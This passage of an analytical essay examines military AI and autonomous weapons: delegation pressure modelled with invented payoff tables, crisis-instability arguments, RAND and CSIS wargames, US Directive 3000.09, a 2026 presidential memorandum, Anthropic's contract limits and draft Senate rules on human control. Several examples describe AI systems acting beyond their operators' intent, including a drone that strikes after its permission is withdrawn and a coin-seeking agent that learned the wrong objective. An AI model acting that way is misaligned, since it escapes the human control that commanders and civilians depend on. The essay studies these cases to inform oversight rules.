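In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move faster than humans can react, such as in cyber and electronic warfare. Altmann and Sauer quote him admitting that this restraint might not last against a competitor more willing to delegate.

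A second set of invented numbers shows why. Suppose North and South each decide whether their drones around the island need human approval to fire. These are the expected costs to North if fighting breaks out, and South's are the mirror image:

| | South requires approval | South delegates |
|---|---|---|
| North requires approval | 10 | 30 |
| North delegates | 5 | 20 |

North and South each do better by delegating, whatever the other does. Both therefore delegate and lose 20 each, although they would have lost only 10 each if both had kept human approval.

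These figures apply only if the machines work. If accidents add an expected loss of 3 for any side that delegates, each side still does better by delegating, whatever the other does. If they add 12, each side does better by not delegating. If they add 8, the better choice depends on the other side. North loses 13 instead of 10 by delegating alone, but 28 instead of 30 by delegating when South has too, so it delegates only if it expects South to. In that situation, a credible promise by both sides not to delegate could keep people in control, but a rumour that South has already delegated could lead North to break the agreement.

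Paul Scharre, who warned in Foreign Policy that battlefields have no circuit breakers, and Horowitz discuss the same pressure in a 2021 paper for the think tank CNAS. They describe a pace of combat that people can't follow, which some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". Handing control to machines might then seem necessary, but leaders could lose control of escalation and find the war harder to end. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz has also said that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. A government that fears losing within hours has more reason to strike first and to delegate control to machines.

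States can also delegate part of the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish automated self-defence, in which a machine's response could start a conflict, from decision support, in which leaders use software to help decide whether to fight. They think existing AI will soon and inevitably be used more directly in such decisions, partly because states want to keep an advantage over rivals.

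### The instability argument

Altmann and Sauer give one of the fullest arguments that automation makes crises unstable. In their account, machines on both sides act faster than people can deliberate, so rivals delegate decisions to keep up. Their systems then fail in conditions they were not trained for. The other side mistakes a failure for a deliberate attack, and nobody discovers the mistake until it is too late to correct it.

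Automation leaves people less time to decide with some weapons but not with others. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together during a crisis, each programmed to react within a fraction of a second. The software might mistake sunlight glinting off metal for a rocket's flame and counter-attack. But drones shooting at drones don't force a president to decide that fast. Faster software can even give leaders more time. If it confirms a missile launch after one minute instead of five, and the missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, leaders have 19 minutes to think instead of 15. An automated reaction could still threaten leaders' larger decision if it damaged something vital, as a cyberattack would if it spread into a nuclear command network.

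Critics doubt that states will let machines decide when to use force, because armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* adds that technical, organisational and budget barriers will cause many American projects to fail, or to be fielded but little used. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch, although arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to order one. The critics are persuasive about nuclear launch but less so about drones and air defences, because Patriot and Aegis have been able to fire without human approval for decades.

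Even for nuclear weapons, some governments have stronger reasons to delegate than others. Horowitz expects the temptation to be greatest for countries that doubt their forces would survive an attack, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond. Autocrats may also prefer machines to soldiers who might refuse orders out of opposition to the regime.

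The best-supported premise is that systems fail in unfamiliar conditions. Maven, for example, had trouble with bad weather and new terrain. Altmann and Sauer add that nobody can test in advance how two rival swarms will interact, because neither side will share its software with the other. Even simple programs can interact in ways their owners don't expect. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. Developers also have to train nuclear warning systems on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to learn from.

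One reply is that people fail in unfamiliar conditions too. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a report on two wargames, offers another. Wars are rare, so software trained on past crises would probably treat extra surveillance flights as routine rather than as a sign of war. That would make it less likely than a frightened general to raise a false alarm, but it could also miss the rare flights that do precede an attack.

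Whether a failure looks deliberate depends on what the other side already believes. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false signs of nuclear attack several times, and each time someone doubted them. Governments that know how often software fails may find it easier to believe that a drone attack was an accident, though an aggressor could falsely claim one. Altmann and Sauer note that a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may look identical from outside, because the difference can be a single checkbox on a screen.

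Predictable behaviour can reduce the confusion. According to Breaking Defense, experts in a CNAS and Hoover Institution wargame about drones in the Indo-Pacific concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refuses. If North's drones always keep five kilometres from South's ships, one that comes within 500 metres looks more like a malfunction. But if relations are already bad, it could look more like an attack, so the benefit is plausible but not certain.

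The claim that correction comes too late is the weakest premise, though its supporters have a point about warning time. Cold War officers could check an alarm because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* argues that the lesson of Petrov's false alarm was to protect the time between an alert and a response, and that every structural trend in military AI now works against this. But a mistaken exchange between drones is over in seconds, and leaders can then spend days deciding whether to answer it. They have to hurry only if they expect a further attack to destroy their ability to respond. A country with well-hidden submarines can wait to find out what happened, while one with a few missiles at known sites may feel that it can't.

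Crises can still be unstable without this premise. The first-strike model requires only that leaders think their forces are vulnerable and an attack is likely, even if nothing malfunctions and no decisions are delegated.

### Information, commitment and slower wars

Some researchers expect the same technology to make crises more stable. In *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?* (2023), advertised as an Australian National University talk, Ben Zala called for distinguishing between the different risks AI poses to stability and looking for uses that would make relations between nuclear powers stable again.

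The most obvious way automated targeting might stabilise a crisis is by providing better information. CSIS objects that accounts of accidental war often ignore how more information can reduce tension. In the model, software that shows North that South's missiles are still in their garrisons lowers $p$. But the same images show North where to aim, which raises $b$ for South. Information about intentions is therefore more stabilising than information about where weapons are, but satellites are much better at providing the second kind. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* proposes a use of AI that avoids this problem, in which leaders explore many hypothetical crises before a real one to find out where escalation tends to get out of control.

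Automation could also make a threat more believable. Adam Lowther, an American defence specialist quoted in Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, argued that the United States may need an automated nuclear retaliation system that would work even if an attack killed its leaders. If South's retaliation became certain, North's loss from striking first might rise from 60 to 75. With $b$ at 80, North's threshold would rise from 0.75 to 0.94. However, an automated system could retaliate against an attack that never happened. A 1% chance of this each year would amount to a 26% chance over 30 years. A country with secure submarines gains little from such a system, because its rival already expects retaliation.

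Others, such as Goldfarb and Lindsay, expect AI to bring uncertainty and organisational friction instead of rapid robotic wars. If they are right, an opening strike decides less, and $b$ stays close to $a$. But a government that wrongly expected a quick victory could still strike first. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes a great deal of hype about AI's effect on deterrence, especially from technologists. Johnson disagrees with those who see continuity, and argues in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply.

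Horowitz tries to reconcile the two camps by comparing how much people trust a system with how well it works. People often trust new technology too much at first, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. After some accidents, they may trust it too little, and officers might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, trust and performance should converge. Horowitz acknowledges that real technologies don't always follow this path.

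This explains how both camps could be right at different times, but it would be hard to disprove because almost any outcome fits one of the stages. Horowitz's other claim, that countries confident in their second-strike forces should be less willing to use AI in risky ways, is easier to test. Researchers could compare what the nuclear powers adopt over the next decade, although there are only nine of them and much of what they adopt will be secret.

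### RAND's wargame

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame set in a future where China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause a crisis to escalate just as fast.

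In an interview published as RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said that the machines in the game escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. People died in the game, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The designers had wondered whether robots might simply destroy each other without anyone caring.

Players also switched their systems to different autonomous settings to show resolve, much as a government might put its bombers on alert. In a real crisis, the enemy might not be able to see the setting, or might see it and believe that its rival had given up control and that waiting had become more dangerous. RAND also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

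The game shows how systems that act quickly could surprise the people in charge of them, but not how often they would. Wong and colleagues call their report exploratory. The game had no comparison group that played the same crisis without autonomous systems. It also used no real autonomous fleet, so the machines' behaviour depended on choices that people made for the game.

### CSIS's two wargames

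CSIS did use a comparison group in two tabletop games it ran in 2023 with 29 players, each of whom had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange, has a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. CSIS randomly assigned players to two groups whose briefings differed only in the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group knew how capable the AI was, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how capable it was or how Purple used it.

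Purple's moves were scripted and became more violent over three rounds. In the first round, players picked three responses to the crisis from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple's missiles hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange and killed four of Green's military advisers. Players chose a military response and which part of Purple's military network it should affect. In the third, Purple struck Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

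In the first round, CSIS found no significant difference between the groups in the kind or overall severity of their responses. However, players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level of response ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Players who didn't know chose a middling level in 60% of their responses, compared with 36%. CSIS interprets this as an attempt to probe Purple's abilities. The groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation in the second and third rounds.

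Only one comparison produced a significant difference. After the large attack in the third round, the group that knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes, while the uninformed group chose a more aggressive but still non-nuclear response. Some members of the uninformed group argued for "escalating to de-escalate" to make up for what they did not know. If this holds in general, secrecy about military AI could make a war more violent even if the AI itself works well.

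The discussions suggest why ignorance might have this effect. Players who knew about Purple's AI considered confusing the software that advised its leaders, to slow the crisis. The others preferred to destroy Purple's weapons because they could not tell what interfering with its software would do. Some worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its models working from outdated information and giving worse advice.

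CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise as to destabilise, but the games had too few players to support this, with about 14 in each group. If not knowing about Purple's AI doubled the share of players who chose an aggressive response, from 30% to 60%, a comparison of this size would have only about a one in three chance of detecting it. The one significant result could also be a false positive. CSIS reports six main comparisons, and if each independently had a 5% chance of a false positive, there was a 26% chance of at least one.

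The design of the games limits what they can show more than the number of players does. Purple had AI in both groups, so the games tested the effect of knowing about a rival's AI, not the effect of having AI. The players could talk before they decided, and no machine acted before they had finished. Purple attacked first in every game, whatever Green did. The games therefore provide some evidence about how people respond to an attack by a rival whose software they don't understand, but almost none about whether they would strike first.

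## What laws and policies require of human control

North and South would both be better off if they kept human approval for their drones, but each has a reason to delegate unless it trusts the other not to. States have made few binding promises not to delegate. Most limits on military AI are rules that armed forces set for themselves and can rewrite. The US rules are unusually detailed, and in 2026 the White House, Congress and a Pentagon supplier fought over them.

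### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that doesn't exist.

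More specific provisions require a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The drone in the shipping case would have broken this rule by following a launcher over the ridge at 6:20, regardless of what its score rewarded.

The requirements depend largely on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. A missile fired at a specific launcher is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent into a valley to attack any launcher it finds is autonomous.

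Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Before development, the officials check that the design limits time and area and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves unexpectedly. Someone must also monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could lead to failures. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review.

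Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, which seems to cover Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx in their usual roles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, written before the 2023 revision, reported that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full review. The rule may have discouraged weapons that would need the review, or designers may have stayed within the exemptions. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

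The directive requires the Pentagon to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It doesn't require the lowest possible level, which is reasonable in principle because a weapon could reach that level only by never firing. But the Pentagon decides what level is acceptable and doesn't publish it, so outsiders can't check it.

### Legal reviews of weapons

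Lawyers also review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

Such a review could stop a drone that can't tell launchers from timber lorries, but not one whose value table rates fuel stores at 6 when they should be 2, because an enemy's military fuel store is a lawful target at either value. The review also happens before anyone knows which strikes the weapon will carry out. If engineers later retrain the software, its behaviour may no longer match what the lawyers examined. The directive addresses this by requiring new tests after changes and legal reviews of modified weapons.

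### The order to speed up military AI

President Trump's main order on military AI is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to give their staff access to the most advanced models without delay. Commanders remain responsible for how their forces use AI.

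The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". The steerability requirement is the closest US policy comes to a rule against divergence, but the memorandum doesn't specify who sets the objectives or how to check that the system learned them. Designers can shape a system's behaviour and still train it to pursue the wrong objective, as happened with the coin-seeking agent that learned to run to the right.

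The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and must then review it every year. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how he would reduce them if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. In early December there was still no public sign of a revised directive, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

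In October a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always closely follow its own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects surveyed included target recognition and a system for seeing through camouflage.

### Anthropic's contract as a limit

A supplier can impose limits that the law doesn't. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) recounts that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove the two limits, and in February and March the Pentagon retaliated, partly by labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

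Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He didn't claim that such weapons could never be acceptable. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic forbade, but that a company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

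The Pentagon has a good argument about dependence. If planning software stops working in the middle of a campaign, the staff using it could lose people, and voters can't remove a company's executives. But "any lawful use" limits very little when the law doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Anthropic's argument about reliability applies to particular models and has to be tested again for each new one, and the Pentagon is better placed than a supplier to test a model inside a weapon.

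Anthropic's contract terms were a weak limit. Their only restriction on weapons concerned fully autonomous ones, so they did not stop Maven from proposing targets in Iran for officers to approve. According to Palantir, the Pentagon had replaced Claude by October without any effect on operations, so the terms no longer restrict those operations.

### The Senate's defence bill

Congress could set limits that neither a new defence secretary nor a new supplier could remove. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the annual defence act. Under the bill, as the Arms Control Association describes it, these systems would have to:

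- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or stop them;
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give the people in charge enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The bill would also put the directive's review process into law and create a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

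Under the bill, commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would essentially prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would put the directive's undefined phrase into law, although the bill's list of required features makes the phrase more concrete. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to establish that the systems work against realistic enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

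The phrase about ultimate responsibility comes from Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that the provision would effectively override Trump's order by keeping people in the "kill chain". That is too strong if it means a person must approve every attack, because the directive the provision would write into law does not require this. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the war with Iran.

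The House Armed Services Committee's version went further in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, because lawmakers were concerned about AI that generates target lists.

None of this was law in early December, because both chambers still had to pass the defense authorization act and the president had to sign it. The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) went onto the Senate calendar on 15 June. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and appears to be a compromise between the two chambers. Its first two titles, on procurement and research, cover narrower matters such as the autonomy of uncrewed ships, so any general rule on human judgment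 would have to come in a later title.

### Meaningful human control

Outside the United States, the debate is often about "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised from 2013. No treaty defines it. Campaigners usually use it to mean that a person understands what a weapon will attack and in what surroundings, and can stop it in time.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two more exact conditions for human control. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and at least one person must understand the system well enough to bear moral responsibility for what it does. A system could fail both conditions even if a commander held its remote control.

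The US wording concerns judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch. Suppose a commander studies the valley, finds no houses, limits the drone to six hours and sends it out. An hour later, the enemy jams its radio. The commander may have exercised appropriate judgment, and the drone may still be within its limits. But nobody can stop it if a school bus arrives, so the drone is no longer acceptable under a strict reading of meaningful human control.

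Governments that use the stricter phrase, "meaningful human control", don't always interpret it strictly. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British doctrine as calling for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American "appropriate levels". NATO's principles combine appropriate judgment and care with clear human responsibility. A requirement for a radio link, a time limit or a person who sees the target would affect the drone more than the choice between "judgment" and "control".

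### The agreement in Geneva

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want international rules on autonomous weapons, or a ban. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing such rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years, until late 2028, to produce a text.

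The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty there. States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but without the largest military powers.

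A non-binding text could still help, for instance by setting safe distances between drones and ships that make a malfunction easier to recognise. It would do less to reduce the pressure to delegate, because neither North nor South could rely on the other to comply.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have made one joint commitment on AI and nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and includes no means of verification. It also covers only the decision itself, so software that warns of an attack, or that ranks a command bunker as the top target in a conventional war, could push leaders towards using nuclear weapons without violating it.

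Guidance issued under Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from removing people from steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. Trump's June order rescinded both the memorandum and the guidance. The Senate bill would forbid by statute the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

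### Three strikes

Three earlier examples show how far these rules reach. In the first, an officer approves a guided bomb strike on the government building. The building is a military target and the software has identified it correctly, but the table still lists its value as 10 after secret talks have lowered it to −2. In the second, the armed drone destroys a launcher five minutes after the commander withdrew permission. In the third, officers follow their usual procedure and approve a missile strike on a barracks that became a school years earlier.

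| Rule | Wrong political value | Permission withdrawn | Stale data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Yes, if the drone can receive the recall | Only for autonomous weapons |
| Legal review of weapons | No | No | No |
| Duty to verify targets | No | No | Yes |
| Joint Chiefs' targeting manual | Yes, if staff know about the talks | Only before launch | Partly, because vetting is optional |
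| Senate bill (not law) | At most, keeps records | Yes | At most, keeps records |

Directive 3000.09 has almost no bearing on the strike on the government building. The bomb counts as semi-autonomous because an officer selected the target, and the directive excludes software that isn't a weapon system. It also lists "prioritizing selected targets" among the tasks a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. Its definition of an unintended engagement doesn't cover the strike, because the officer meant to hit the building.

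The law of war protects civilians but does not protect negotiations. The only rule that helps is the Joint Chiefs' requirement to refer strikes with serious political consequences to the defense secretary or the president, and it works only if the staff know that a strike could have such consequences. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which is philosophical and not binding, the strike was outside meaningful human control even though a person approved it, because the ranking could not change in response to the talks.

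Of these failures, the directive best addresses the drone that receives a recall order and carries on. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon, and the Pentagon's AI principles require the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Such a drone would clearly break these rules.

If jamming blocks the recall, the answer is less clear. When the drone took off, the commander intended it to stop at six, and it is still within that limit. The directive doesn't require every autonomous weapon to have a working radio link, but the Senate bill requires a way to intervene or stop an attack, which could be read as requiring such a link. A lock that disarms the drone unless headquarters renews its permission every ten minutes might also satisfy the bill, though the drone could still fire at five past two if headquarters had last renewed permission at one fifty-eight.

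The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies directly to the former barracks, and in Sari's reading it continues until the attack begins. People can argue about how much checking is feasible for a staff in the first hours of a war, but there is less room for argument if the database carries a warning that its entries are out of date, as it did before the strike on Minab. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar quoted by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, blames both the people who failed to update the database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

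The directive requires officials who approve an autonomous weapon to confirm that someone will monitor changes in its data inputs, but no such check applies to a missile that people aim using an old database. Extending the requirement to target databases would address the failure more directly than another rule about human judgment, because people had already exercised their judgment on the information they had.

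### Whether any rule covers target values

None of these rules requires anyone to review how target values are set, though some come close. The directive requires data sources that the relevant staff can audit, but only for weapons. When its senior reviewers examine how an autonomous weapon selects targets, they assess the risk to things that aren't targets, not whether one target is worth more than another. The Joint Chiefs forbid officers from relying on a numeric process alone for strikes that may kill civilians, but that rule doesn't cover how the numbers are produced.

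The Senate's record-keeping rule could help after a bad strike. If the records included the value table, investigators could find the value of 10 assigned to the building and ask who had last reviewed it, without having to reconstruct the calculation decades later, as Dell and Querubin did for Vietnam. But the records would not prevent that strike, and the rule might not apply to Maven if the Pentagon treats it only as planning software.

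Definitions are the main obstacle. One bill in the U.S. Congress would define an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself. That is broader than the directive's "select and engage", but it still covers only weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current directive, that could make some targeting software subject to the senior review for the first time.

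Even then, the reviewers would see the software before it was fielded, and the values that matter may change during a war. Three senior officials would have to approve each adjustment to a fuel store's value if every new value counted as a substantial change, but the review would miss the values if none did. A more practical rule would regulate the table of values directly. It could require a named official to approve each value, set a date on which the value expires, and give someone who knows about any negotiations the power to suspend it. Secret talks would protect a building only if that person knew about them. The Pentagon could adopt this rule without deciding whether Maven is a weapon.
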